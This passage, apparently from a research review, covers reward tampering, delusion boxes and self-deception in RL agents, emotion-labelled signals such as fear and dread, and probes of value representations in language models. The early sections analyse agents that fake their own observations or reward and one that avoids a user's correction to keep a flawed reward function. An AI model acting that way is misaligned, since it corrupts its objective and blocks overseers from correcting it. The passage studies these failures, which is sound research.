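The second premise is hard to meet. An agent that updates its probabilities correctly can't plan to become more optimistic by looking for evidence, because the average of the forecasts it might end up with equals its current forecast. To do so, it would have to interfere with how evidence changes its forecast, for example by reading only good reviews and then forgetting how it had chosen them. An agent that could edit its own memory or code might do this more directly.

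*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a related shortcut, a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. If reward arrives as part of the observation, the agent can set its reward to the maximum of 1 at every step.

The agent may not be sure that the device works. Let $P$ be the probability that it does and $\bar{r}$ the average reward without it. Trying the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1 - P)$, even if the agent would get the full reward of 1 in a world without the box. The agent therefore uses the box if

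$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

If the agent usually earns 0.5, it needs to be about 67% sure. Ring and Orseau argue that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their observations would use the box too. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, because observations it wrote itself would teach it nothing about the outside world.

However, the agent that receives reward doesn't have to deceive itself, because it can know that its observations are fake and still get 1 per step. An agent rewarded for its expectations would get nothing from a forecast it knew to be false, so it would have to change what it believes. Self-deception is therefore harder for this agent, but also more damaging, because the agent would then plan with the false belief.

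### Judging a plan by present forecasts

One reply is that a sensible agent has no reason to carry out a plan to deceive itself if it judges that plan by its current beliefs, because it knows that the outcome won't improve.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a similar result for agents that can rewrite their own goals. It describes a chess program that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. The program uses the bug if it scores the future by the utility function it will have then, but not if it scores the future by its present function, because it predicts that it would stop trying to win. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent both foresees the effects and judges them by its present utility function.

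For example, an agent might be waiting one step for a reward that it correctly expects to be 10. Savouring adds 0.2 times whatever reward it expects, so it gets 12 in total. By giving up 1 unit of reward, it can make itself expect 20 instead.

| How the agent scores the plan | Savouring | Reward | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the false forecast for everything | 4 | 20 | −1 | 23 |
| Predicts the real reward and the savouring it will really get | 4 | 10 | −1 | 13 |
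| Counts savouring only at the rate its present forecast supports | 2 | 10 | −1 | 11 |

An agent that uses the false forecast for everything goes ahead, and an agent that predicts the reward correctly avoids that mistake. But correct prediction isn't enough. The agent in the middle row knows that it will be wrong about the reward and will be rewarded for being wrong, and it goes ahead because 13 is more than 12.

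The reply works only for the agent in the bottom row, which gives no credit for savouring based on a false forecast. For that agent, savouring is an extra weight of 0.2 on the reward itself rather than credit for a state of mind, and a false belief can't increase the reward.

The proof doesn't cover the middle row, because it assumes that utility depends only on the agent's observations and its actions in the world, not on changes the agent makes to itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws a related distinction between tampering with the reward function and tampering with the information that the function receives. The delusion box is an example of the second. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function has no reason to change that function, but it can still feed the function false information.

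Anticipating a change to its reward function can also lead an agent to protect a mistake in that function. In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent walks past a user who corrects it. If the agent plans by its present function and takes into account how a correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and collects rocks.

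Another approach is to define reward over the agent's model of the world instead of over its observations, as Hibbard proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent then gains nothing by faking an observation if it knows the observation is fake. This requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that a bad model would cause simpler failures first, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. However, an agent rewarded for its expectations could increase its reward by corrupting its model.

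An agent that would never choose to deceive itself may still have distorted forecasts if something else set them. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a subconscious process gives people optimistic beliefs, and they don't know that they are biased. The economist John Leahy objects that the theory lets beliefs be chosen only once, before the first period, which makes it more like a model of parents choosing what their children believe. In his alternative, the agent can distort its beliefs, but the penalty is larger when the distortion would be easier to detect. Training could shape an artificial agent's beliefs as parents shape a child's. If training rewarded high forecasts, it could produce an optimistic agent, even if the trained agent judged every plan by its present forecasts.

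## Signals in learning agents that have been called hope, fear and dread

Researchers who build learning agents often name the agents' internal quantities after emotions. Some want a robot to show people how its learning is going, and others want to know what emotions do for animals. They disagree about which quantity should get which name. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveyed 52 papers, whose definitions of fear included pain, pain combined with novelty, and the worst value an agent had ever estimated for an action.

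When an agent faces a future loss, the main candidates for fear or dread are a low value estimate, a negative TD error, a prediction of a negative TD error, and a penalty that the agent receives at each step of the wait. Only the penalty is dread in Loewenstein's sense, because the other signals are forecasts or corrections to forecasts.

### From low values to predicted errors

Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014), in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that joy and distress are positive and negative TD errors, weighted by how unlikely the event was, and that hope and fear are positive and negative state values $V(s)$. They argued that a signal deserves an emotion's name to the extent that it behaves like the emotion, and they tested their signals in a simulated agent collecting rewards in a maze. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, as they do in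 infants, and joy faded when the same reward kept coming. They could not confirm that lower expectations reduce hope and make joy more intense.

A single number can't be positive and negative at once, so it can't represent hope and fear together, though a person can feel both. An agent with equal chances of gaining and losing 10 has a value of 0, which would mean it feels neither. *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (Broekens and Baarslag, 2014) therefore splits the value into the contributions from good paths and from bad ones. Without discounting, this agent then has a hope of 5 and a fear of 5.

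Another problem is that values have no natural zero. Adding 1 to every reward in a run that never ends leaves the best policy unchanged, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it raises every value by 10. A state worth −4 is then worth 6, so a value that was called fear would now be called hope, even though the task is the same. TD errors don't have this problem, because the addition cancels out once the agent has adjusted its estimates.

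Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a similar argument against equating happiness with reward. They define happiness as the TD error and split it into two parts:

$$\underbrace{r - E[r]}_{\text{payout}} \;+\; \gamma\,\underbrace{\bigl(V(s') - E[V(s')]\bigr)}_{\text{good news}}$$

$E$ is the agent's expectation before the step. In their example, an airline passenger gets a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. If she had trusted the plane, the bad news outweighs the drink and she is unhappy. If she had already expected a crash, the announcement changes little, and by this definition she is happy about the drink.

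Daswani and Leike prove that, under their definition of happiness, an agent that knows its environment perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, whatever its policy. They call the reward itself pleasure, so a loss the agent foresaw would still be unpleasant when it came. They also compared their happiness measure with the ratings of 17,658 people who played a gambling game on their phones. Its average correlation with the ratings was 0.56, compared with 0.59 for a measure based on reward alone. They call the result inconclusive because players expected to win close to nothing on average, which made the two measures nearly the same.

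*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) extends the idea to all emotions. Joy and distress are actual TD errors, while hope and fear are TD errors that the agent anticipates by imagining what might happen. Broekens describes his wife holding on to his six-year-old son as the boy looked into a ravine. She was afraid because she could imagine him falling, and he wasn't afraid because he wasn't thinking ahead. Disappointment and relief are corrections to anticipated errors.

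This theory explains why people get used to good fortune, since a reward that always comes produces no error. It also reverses what Broekens had proposed with Jacobs and Jonker: under this theory, an agent that has fully learned its values no longer fears anything it knows is coming, however low those values are. Broekens tentatively suggests that a low value may correspond to a bad mood instead.

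### Fear from simulated futures

Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), turned anticipated errors into a calculation. Their agent learns a model of its environment and simulates many paths forward from its current state $s_0$. For each state $s'$ that it might reach, it computes how much better or worse off it would be than it now expects, weighted by the probability of getting there. Fear is the most negative result:

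$$F(s_0) = \min_{s'} \sum_{\text{paths to } s'} \Pr(\text{path})\,\bigl[\,R(\text{path}) + \gamma^d\, V(s') - V(s_0)\,\bigr]$$

$R(\text{path})$ is the discounted reward along a path of $d$ steps. The bracketed term is a TD error over the whole path instead of a single step. Hope is the most positive result, and either signal is zero if no state gives a result with the right sign.

In one test, an agent controlled a simulated taxi delivering a passenger, and 30% of drop-off attempts failed. The agent first completed the task after about 400 steps, but its hope signal was absent because it had not yet encountered a failure and predicted certain success. The signal appeared at around step 500, after the first failed drop-off. In a version of Pac-Man, the hope signal was weak when the agent was right beside its target pellet, because it predicted that it was almost certain to get it. The signal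 was strongest just before corners, where the agent might find no ghost waiting.

The fear signal depended on how the agent chose its moves as well as on the danger. On a path beside a cliff, an agent that sometimes moved at random had a much stronger fear signal right next to the edge, since it might step off. An agent that rarely chose bad moves had a stronger signal further away, where it might still move onto slippery ground. The search also had to be thorough enough to find the danger. With 100 simulated paths of four steps, the agent detected the cliff from four squares away, but with 15 paths it sometimes missed the cliff.

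These agents chose their actions using only ordinary action values, so removing the hope and fear signals would not have changed what they did.

### A certain loss ten steps away

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 will unavoidably lose 10 on its tenth step from now and receive no other rewards. Its value estimates have accounted for this loss since it began learning, so its current estimate is $-10 \times 0.9^9 = -3.87$. After one step the estimate falls to −4.30, but the TD error is $0 + 0.9 \times (-4.30) + 3.87 = 0$. The error stays at zero on every later step, including the one when the loss occurs.

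The table compares this case with uncertain losses, where the agent does not find out until the tenth step whether the loss occurs. The waiting penalty is 0.2 times the discounted expected loss, as in the earlier examples of dread. The value estimate does not include this penalty.

| Chance of the loss | Value estimate | TD error on the next step | Predicted TD error (fear) | Waiting cost on the next step |
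|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.39 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.08 |
| 50% | −1.94 | 0 | −0.97 | −0.39 |
| 90% | −3.49 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.70 |
| 100% | −3.87 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |

An agent facing a certain loss is most afraid if fear is defined as a low value, but not afraid at all if fear is defined as a predicted TD error. When the loss has probability $p$, Moerland and colleagues' formula gives a fear of $3.87\,p(1-p)$, so the agent is as afraid at 90% as at 10%. As the loss becomes more likely, so does a negative TD error, but the error is also smaller because the agent has already lowered its expectations.

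People don't seem to work this way. The volunteers in Berns's and Story's experiments knew that shocks were coming, and many chose more pain to get it over with. Broekens could reply that people never fully absorb bad news, so they go through part of the adjustment again each time they imagine the event. He says that brooding on a bad outcome causes real distress because the brain treats the imagined errors as real. This reply would reconcile the theory with the behavior of people, but it would not apply to an artificial agent whose estimates have converged. *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2025) speculatively proposes making fear a separate learned store of negative value that fades slowly, so an agent built that way could still fear a loss it was certain would happen.

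The waiting cost behaves most like dread in people. It is highest when the loss is certain, and it rises from 0.77 on the first step to 1.80 on the last step before the loss. But once the agent has learned to expect these costs, they don't produce TD errors either, because its value estimate at the start already includes them (−10.85 instead of −3.87) and each cost arrives when expected. A researcher who monitored only TD errors would therefore miss these costs, although they make up most of the agent's expected loss.

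### Telling dread from a forecast by behaviour

An agent with dread may choose to take an unavoidable loss sooner. Suppose a researcher offers to replace the loss of 10 on the tenth step with a smaller or larger loss now. An agent that only discounts at 0.9 accepts a loss of up to 3.87, and one that doesn't discount accepts up to 10. The agent with the waiting penalty accepts up to 10.85. No discount factor between 0 and 1 can explain accepting a loss above 10 now, so this choice is good evidence of a waiting penalty.

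An agent's choice to take a loss sooner isn't yet evidence of dread, because waiting might reduce its reward for some other reason. If an agent in a maze loses 1 unit of reward per step, for example, it would hurry towards anything that ended the run. The researcher should therefore repeat the choice with a harmless event in place of the loss and see whether the agent still hurries.

Weak dread is harder to detect. If the waiting cost were 0.1 times the expected loss instead of 0.2, the agent would accept a loss of up to 7.36 now, as would an agent with no dread and a discount factor of about 0.97. Offering both agents delayed gains would help distinguish them. The agent without dread would value a gain of 10 on the tenth step at 7.36, while the dreading agent would value it at only 3.87 unless it also savoured gains.

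A researcher could also test whether the agent gives up reward to avoid learning about a possible loss that it can't prevent. An agent that only forecasts the loss has no reason to do this, and neither does one whose dread is proportional to the probability of the loss. Giving up reward therefore suggests that surprise strengthens dread, as in Iigaya's model, but an agent that doesn't do so may still have dread. Some agents also have strategic reasons to stay ignorant, for instance if they expect their later selves to misuse the information.

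Finally, the agent could make unrelated choices during the wait, such as between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble. An unavoidable loss or a fixed penalty for waiting lowers the value of both options equally, so neither should affect an agent that picks the higher value. If these choices did change, that would suggest a state that affects the agent's decisions more broadly. Moerland and colleagues' survey describes a robot, Maggie, with such a state. When Maggie's fear signal switches on, it becomes part of the situation the robot perceives, and the robot learns separate action values for when the signal is on.

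This test can also give a false positive. Under one rule in Broekens's paper, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to its value. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, it picks the better one 67% of the time. An unrelated future gain of 10 raises the values to 12 and 11, and the agent then picks the better action only 52% of the time, although nothing resembling an emotion is involved.

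Experiments on people show why the choice of test for dread matters. In *Temporal Dynamics of Uncertainty Cause Anxiety and Avoidance* (Holley, Varga and colleagues, 2024), people could give up money to escape a possible electric shock. According to PsyPost's *Scientists prove Alfred Hitchcock right*, they left more often and reported more anxiety when the hazard rate was high, even though the overall chance of a shock was the same. The hazard rate is the chance that a shock would come now, given that it had not come yet. But leaving avoided the shock as well as the wait, so an agent that forecast the shock accurately but felt no dread might have left too. The anxiety ratings are better evidence of dread, but most artificial agents can't provide them.

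### Do the emotion words add anything?

A sceptic can point out that calling a negative TD error "distress" does not change the equations. The names can also seem arbitrary. Broekens notes in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion* that a feeling of control could equally well be defined as the gap between the values of the present and next situations or as the gap between the best and worst next situations. *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (2024) acknowledges that it relies on face validity, meaning that its labels look reasonable, and that it does not measure how the emotions affect behaviour.

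Emotion words can also mislead. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, averaged the size of a simulated cleaning robot's last five TD errors to show human teachers when it was learning. The signal was strongest where the robot broke vases and stayed strong there late in training, which they compare to trauma. The signal stayed strong because the robot learned to avoid the vases, so it rarely went back and its estimates there remained inaccurate. Hilpert and colleagues say that readers should not take "trauma" literally and that they don't claim the TD error is equivalent to an emotion.

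Calling a signal "fear" can be a hypothesis that it does what fear does, which researchers can test. *Modeling the Experience of Emotion* (2009) describes a logical version of an emotion theory in which an agent can fear that a plan will fail only if it also hopes the plan will work. This implies that nobody fears a loss they have no plan to avoid, which is hard to reconcile with people's dread of unavoidable shocks. The theorists might not have noticed this implication without writing the theory out formally.

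This reply justifies a name only if someone runs the checks. Broekens proposes that a labelled signal should fit emotion theory, reproduce general patterns such as habituation, and match measured intensities of emotion. In 2018 he considered the first two checks done for his own labels and left the third to future work. None of these checks requires the agent to feel anything. Broekens holds that learning machines only simulate emotions, and Daswani and Leike set consciousness aside.

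## Estimates of future success inside neural networks

Moerland and colleagues could read their agents' value estimates directly because they wrote the program that stored them. A large neural network has no variable labelled "value", so researchers have to look for an estimate of future success in its internal activations.

### A puzzle-playing network that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can leave it stuck in a corner and make the puzzle unsolvable. Playing well usually means looking several moves ahead.

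*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban well without being given a planner or a model of the game. It was trained by reinforcement learning for 250 million steps. Before each move, it runs three rounds of internal computation, called ticks. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the 8-by-8 board.

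The researchers guessed that a planning network would store two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). They ran the network for 3,000 games, labelled every square with what the network went on to do, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the 32 numbers in the network's memory for that square. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute the labels itself. Probes trained on the raw board instead did far worse.

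The probes' predictions for the whole board trace routes from boxes to targets, and the researchers could watch these routes form from tick to tick. The network extends several routes at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some games it starts with a short route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before it started, the routes predicted its later moves more and more accurately over the 15 extra ticks.

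To test whether the routes affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short route or a long one. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" direction to the memory of squares on the short route, and the appropriate movement direction to the first square of the long one. The network then solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random directions of similar size. Similar changes to a box's route worked less often, from 56% of the time in the first layer to 81% in the third, compared with 32% and 4% for random directions.

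The timing also fits this account. The routes became readable around the point in training when extra time began to help the network solve more levels.

The probes read this network's forecast of its own moves, not an estimate of the reward those moves will bring. The network presumably compares routes somehow, since it drops bad ones, but the evidence for that comparison is individual examples. Studies of language models have looked for the reward estimate itself.

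### Prediction errors in a model trained on text

To check that the TD-like feature they had found in Llama 3 70B responded to surprises, Demircan and colleagues changed the rewards or the effects of the choices partway through some runs of their two-choice game. The feature jumped when the TD error did. When they multiplied the feature by −10, the features in later layers tracked action values and TD errors less closely, so the later layers probably build on it.

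In a second task, Llama read a record of a simple learning agent finding its way across a 5-by-5 grid and predicted the agent's next move. It predicted the same moves better when the record showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones, so it was using the rewards as well as any pattern in the moves. Zeroing four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error made its predictions much worse, while zeroing unrelated features from the same layers had little effect. The TD errors in this task were those of the agent in the record, so a similar signal in a language model may be part of how it represents another agent.

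In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk among 15 linked words and predicted the next word. One feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the errors of a TD learner that predicts which words will come up later. The best-matching feature for surprise at the next word had a correlation of only 0.18. Setting the first feature to zero reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible score is about 25%, because each word has at least four possible successors. TD errors are a general way to learn about the future, so finding one in a network does not show that the network represents anything as good or bad.

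The researchers trained separate sparse autoencoders for each task. Their results therefore leave open whether Llama uses the same signal in all three.

### Finding the units that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for forecasts of reward in models that solve maths problems. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so value is simply the chance of success. Their method has four steps:

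1. Let the model answer many problems, and record the activity of one layer at every token.
2. Train a small two-layer network, the value probe, to turn that activity into a single number. TD learning pushes its prediction at each token towards its prediction at the next, and its last prediction towards the actual reward.
3. Test the probe on new problems at the end of the question, before the model has written any of its answer.
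4. Rank the layer's units by the total size of the weights that connect them to the probe, remove the lowest-ranked units from the probe's input, and test it again.

Xu and colleagues call each coordinate of the hidden activity a neuron. The probe's predictions hardly got worse when the researchers removed 99% of the neurons. They call the remaining 1% "value neurons". In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 36 of the 3,584 neurons in a layer.

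The predictions are only moderately accurate. The researchers measured them by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probes averaged 0.67 over four models and two sets of questions. The models' stated confidence scored 0.52, so the activity contains information missing from their stated confidence. But question length alone scored 0.62, and for one model it beat the probe on both sets, so the probe may partly be reading how hard the question looks. Probes that read the activity at the end of the finished answer mostly scored above 0.8.

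*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) found similar information in models with 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters, on tasks including coding and tool use. A linear probe that combined hidden activity with the model's uncertainty about each token predicted the expected reward on a question about as well as, and often better than, a separate value network the same size as the language model.

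Choi and colleagues then used these predictions in training. Reinforcement learning is more stable if the update depends on how much the reward exceeds its expected level, which the probe can estimate with little computation. To avoid biasing the update, they had the model write two answers to each question and used the activity from one to predict the expected reward for the other. The resulting models outperformed those trained with a leading method that needs eight answers per question. The training algorithm uses the estimate, but this experiment doesn't show whether the model also uses it when writing an answer.

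### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on maths. They set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time and measured the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. For comparison, they also zeroed the same number of neurons chosen in other ways.

| Units set to zero | Average accuracy across layers 2 to 5 |
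|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random units | 74.6% |
| Units chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Units with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Units chosen by Wanda, a method for pruning networks | 65.8% |

In layer 5, removing the value neurons reduced accuracy to 1.2%. The researchers also tested four more controls in layer 2, using units that earlier work had identified as unusually active or influential. The most damaging control reduced accuracy to 65.8%, while removing the value neurons in the same layer reduced it to 37.0%.

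The damage also depended on the task. Removing value neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that these neurons may be specific to reward.

The length of the answers could also explain this difference. If the damage added a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, a 70-step solution would survive only about half the time, while a one-step answer would survive 99% of the time. A fairer comparison would use a long task that needs no judgement about success, such as copying out a list.

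Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and name two confounds. Probes trained on a different set of answers might select different units. The value neurons may also overlap with units whose activity is unusually large, which many other computations could depend on. Xu and colleagues say that an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results. The size of the effect is another reason for caution, because a model that lost only its forecast of success should make worse decisions about when to check its work or try another method, but still solve many easy problems.

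The units do not seem to come from training on reward. In the same layers, the original Qwen model and its reward-trained version share about 44% of their top 1% of units, compared with about 1% by chance. This overlap doesn't rule out the second confound, because it might arise from units with unusually large activity being the same in both models.

### Units that track changes in the forecast

Dopamine neurons in the brain respond to differences between expected and actual reward. Xu and colleagues therefore call units that predict the TD error "dopamine neurons". They divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. The share of correct endings estimates the value at that point, and the change in value from one paragraph to the next is the TD error. They then trained a probe to predict this error from the average activity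 during the paragraph, using only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3.

In the researchers' examples, the activity of one unit in layer 5 rises when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The overall match is much weaker. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.28 across layers. It fell to 0.15 when the researchers included paragraphs with changes as small as 0.1.

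The predictions are still useful for choosing between drafts. The researchers had three models write four versions of each paragraph and kept the version that the probe scored highest. This gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500, compared with 66.1% for keeping a random version and 67.3% for keeping the version that the model itself rated most likely to be correct. Xu and colleagues say that the units' names describe an analogy in what the units compute and do not imply a biological correspondence.

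### A direction for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a single direction in Qwen3-8B's activity that tracks how well the model's current approach is going. They compared the model's activity just before and just after things went well in a guessing game, rather than training a probe on right and wrong answers.

In the game, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 such games. In each game the player eventually discovers the rule and from then on succeeds at the first attempt. The researchers took the first paragraph written after the discovery and found the point where it satisfies the rule. They averaged Qwen's activity over the tokens after that point and subtracted the average over the tokens before it. The value axis is the mean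 of this difference over all the games.

The axis separated the two kinds of token well in games with 25 new rules. However, tokens after the dash always come later in the paragraph than tokens before it, so the axis might partly track position. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their way of building the axis may have introduced spurious components.

Tests outside the game are more convincing. The researchers gave Qwen 455 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and asked whether it thought its answers were correct. Activity along the axis was higher when Qwen was confident, and dropped just before it backtracked with a word such as "Wait" or "Actually". Activity was also higher on average for correct computer programs than for versions with bugs or shuffled lines.

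Steering shows that the direction also affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed the activity towards high value, Qwen answered "yes" more often when asked whether a partial solution would reach the right answer. It answered "yes" less often when asked whether the solution would be incorrect, so steering did not simply make it agree. It also backtracked less in its solutions and wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Pushing towards low value had the opposite effects, including long, rambling comments.

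High-value steering makes Qwen more likely to continue with its approach whether that approach is right or wrong, so a model that backtracks less is not necessarily better. An overestimated value would have much the same effect in an ordinary agent. Jiang and colleagues note similar effects from steering along a "functional welfare axis", which Han, Chalmers and Izmailov found in models trained on reward.

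### Confidence or desirability

A high value on this axis could mean the model is confident in what it is doing, or that it finds something desirable. To tell these apart, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned 50 copies of Qwen, each to choose a particular word, such as "accordion", from any list containing it. On average, the copies chose their word 88% of the time, up from 27% before training.

If the axis measured desirability, the preferred word should score higher wherever it appears. The researchers tested this in ten of the copies. After training, the word had the highest score of all the options 35.9% of the time when it appeared in the model's own answer, up from 24.1%, but the rate hardly changed when it appeared in the user's list, from 19.3% to 20.2%. Steering a listed option towards high value also did not make the original model choose it more often.

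Another direction behaved more like desirability. The researchers built it by comparing the paragraph in which the player discovered the rule with the next one, written after the first approval. The preferred word's score on this direction rose in both places, and steering an option along it increased how often the model chose that option from 37.7% to 44.1%. In reinforcement learning terms, the value axis looks more like a state value, a forecast for the current run, than like the action values an agent uses to compare its options.

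The confidence can also spread to unrelated work. When the researchers told a fine-tuned copy to use its preferred word in the names of functions and variables, it wrote programs with fewer comments. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote more comments when they had to use it, even though neither word had anything to do with whether the program was correct.

### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

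In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models choose the actions that their hidden activity marks as better. They used two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

In the first task, Grid, a model looks for a goal on a 5-by-5 map and sees only the squares next to it, though it keeps a record of earlier observations. The researchers scored each move by the length of the shortest path to the goal from the square it leads to, treating unseen squares as open. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a model receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase fits a request. To estimate the value of a click on a product, the researchers let the model continue from that click 40 times and averaged the rewards.

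They then trained linear probes to rank the actions and compared the probes' rankings with the models' choices.

| Task and model | Model right | Probe right | Probe right, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 41.4% | 97.9% | 58.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 99.7% | 37.5% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.2% | 98.2% | 34.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 48.7% | 84.3% | 43.9% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2% | 82.3% | 39.8% |
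| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 49.9% | 80.2% | 39.8% |

The reverse case, where the model chose correctly but the probe was wrong, was much rarer, at less than 2% of Grid states and 8% to 13% of WebShop states. Luo and colleagues conclude that models may represent the values of the options but still choose poorly because they fail to use those values.

This could explain why the smaller Qwen model got caught in a loop in 81% of its Grid runs, for example by stepping back and forth between two squares. Probes could still very accurately read the part of the map it had seen, so it apparently still represented the obstacles.

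### Does the probe do the work?

The results in the table could also arise because the probe computes something that the model never computes. Suppose a model's activity stores a product's price in one number and its match with the request in another, and the model never combines them. A linear probe trained on the correct values will learn to add the match and subtract the price. It will then rank products well, even though the model itself never estimates their value.

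Luo and colleagues' main reply is that their probes do better than simple rules. In Grid, they compared the probe with a rule that measures distance to the goal and ignores obstacles. The probe still ranked the moves correctly when a wall forced a detour and the rule failed. In WebShop, they compared it with a rule that counts words shared with the request, which was a strong baseline.

This rules out those particular shortcuts, but the model's activity also contains the visible map, and on a board of 25 squares a probe with thousands of weights might learn to turn that map into good rankings. A stronger control would train the same kind of probe on the visible map itself, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board, or on the activity of a network with random weights. If those probes did nearly as well, the rankings would probably come from the probe rather than the model.

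This objection is weaker for probes that have few weights and for probes trained on the network's own later behaviour instead of on correct answers. The Sokoban probes have both advantages. A probe trained on correct answers can't show what a model "believes" about its options, because it would learn to correct any consistent mistake in the model's own estimates.

### Turning the estimate into better choices

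Steering can test whether the information influences choice. Luo and colleagues found that pushing activity along the probe's direction had little effect when they scaled the push to match the intended change in value. Larger pushes worked in some layers, but not consistently.

One reason is that the best direction for reading a quantity may differ from the direction in which activity moves when that quantity changes. Suppose one unit's activity is the value plus background noise, and a second unit's activity is the same noise alone. A probe reads the value by subtracting the second unit's activity from the first's, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. But when the value rises by 1, only the first unit changes, so the activity moves by $(1, 0)$. Steering along the probe's weights would also lower the second unit's activity, which the network may use for something else.

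The team therefore estimated the natural change directly. For many pairs of situations, they recorded the difference in value $\Delta v$ and the difference in activity $\Delta h$, then fitted a matrix $B$ so that $B\,\Delta v$ was as close as possible to $\Delta h$. To steer by a chosen change in value $\delta v$, they added $B\,\delta v$ to the activity. In the later layers, this method, which they call Natural Value Transport, shifted the models' preferences towards the better action more consistently than the probe's direction did. Neither random directions of the same size nor a version fitted to shuffled pairs reproduced the pattern.

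The researchers then used the probe to identify the better action at each decision and Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it. On 100 new Grid maps, the smaller Qwen model's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, while the other two models gained 6 and 9 percentage points. Some of this improvement may have come from another change: the researchers also replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the board with the valid move that scored highest. In WebShop, the larger Qwen model gained the most, with its average reward rising from 0.358 to 0.452.

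These gains do not answer the objection to probes, because the controller only needs the probe to rank actions correctly. It would work just as well if the probe computed the ranking itself instead of reading it from the model. The steering results are better evidence about the models, because they show that activity associated with value can affect choice. They make a weak or unreliable link between value and choice more likely than no link.

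In the Sokoban network, by contrast, adding the probes' directions was enough to change the route in most levels. This difference may arise because reinforcement learning on a single game rewards a plan only if it changes the network's moves, while a model trained largely on text may learn information about value for other reasons, such as predicting what a character will do next. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing otherwise similar networks.

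### Separating odds from stakes

Even an estimate that a model uses may not be an estimate of reward in general. Xu and colleagues, like Choi and colleagues, used rewards of 0 or 1 and almost no discounting, so their probes can't distinguish a forecast of reward from confidence in being right. Demircan and colleagues' first game varied the number of points, but each pair of choices always gave the same number until the rules changed, so the game didn't vary the odds.

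A better test would offer the same question for 1 point and for 10 points. If the model has a 70% chance of answering correctly, a confidence signal should stay at 0.7, while a value estimate should rise from 0.7 to 7. Xu and colleagues warn that probes may need retraining when a model's policy changes substantially. Researchers comparing a model before and after further training should therefore check that the probe still predicts the model's success.

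## Reward, valence and emotion concepts in language models

Reward and correctness were hard to tell apart in the maths studies. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, used a task with an arbitrary link between symbols and reward. They found a valence representation, meaning internal activity that marks a situation as going well or badly.

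### Reward in a maze of office supplies

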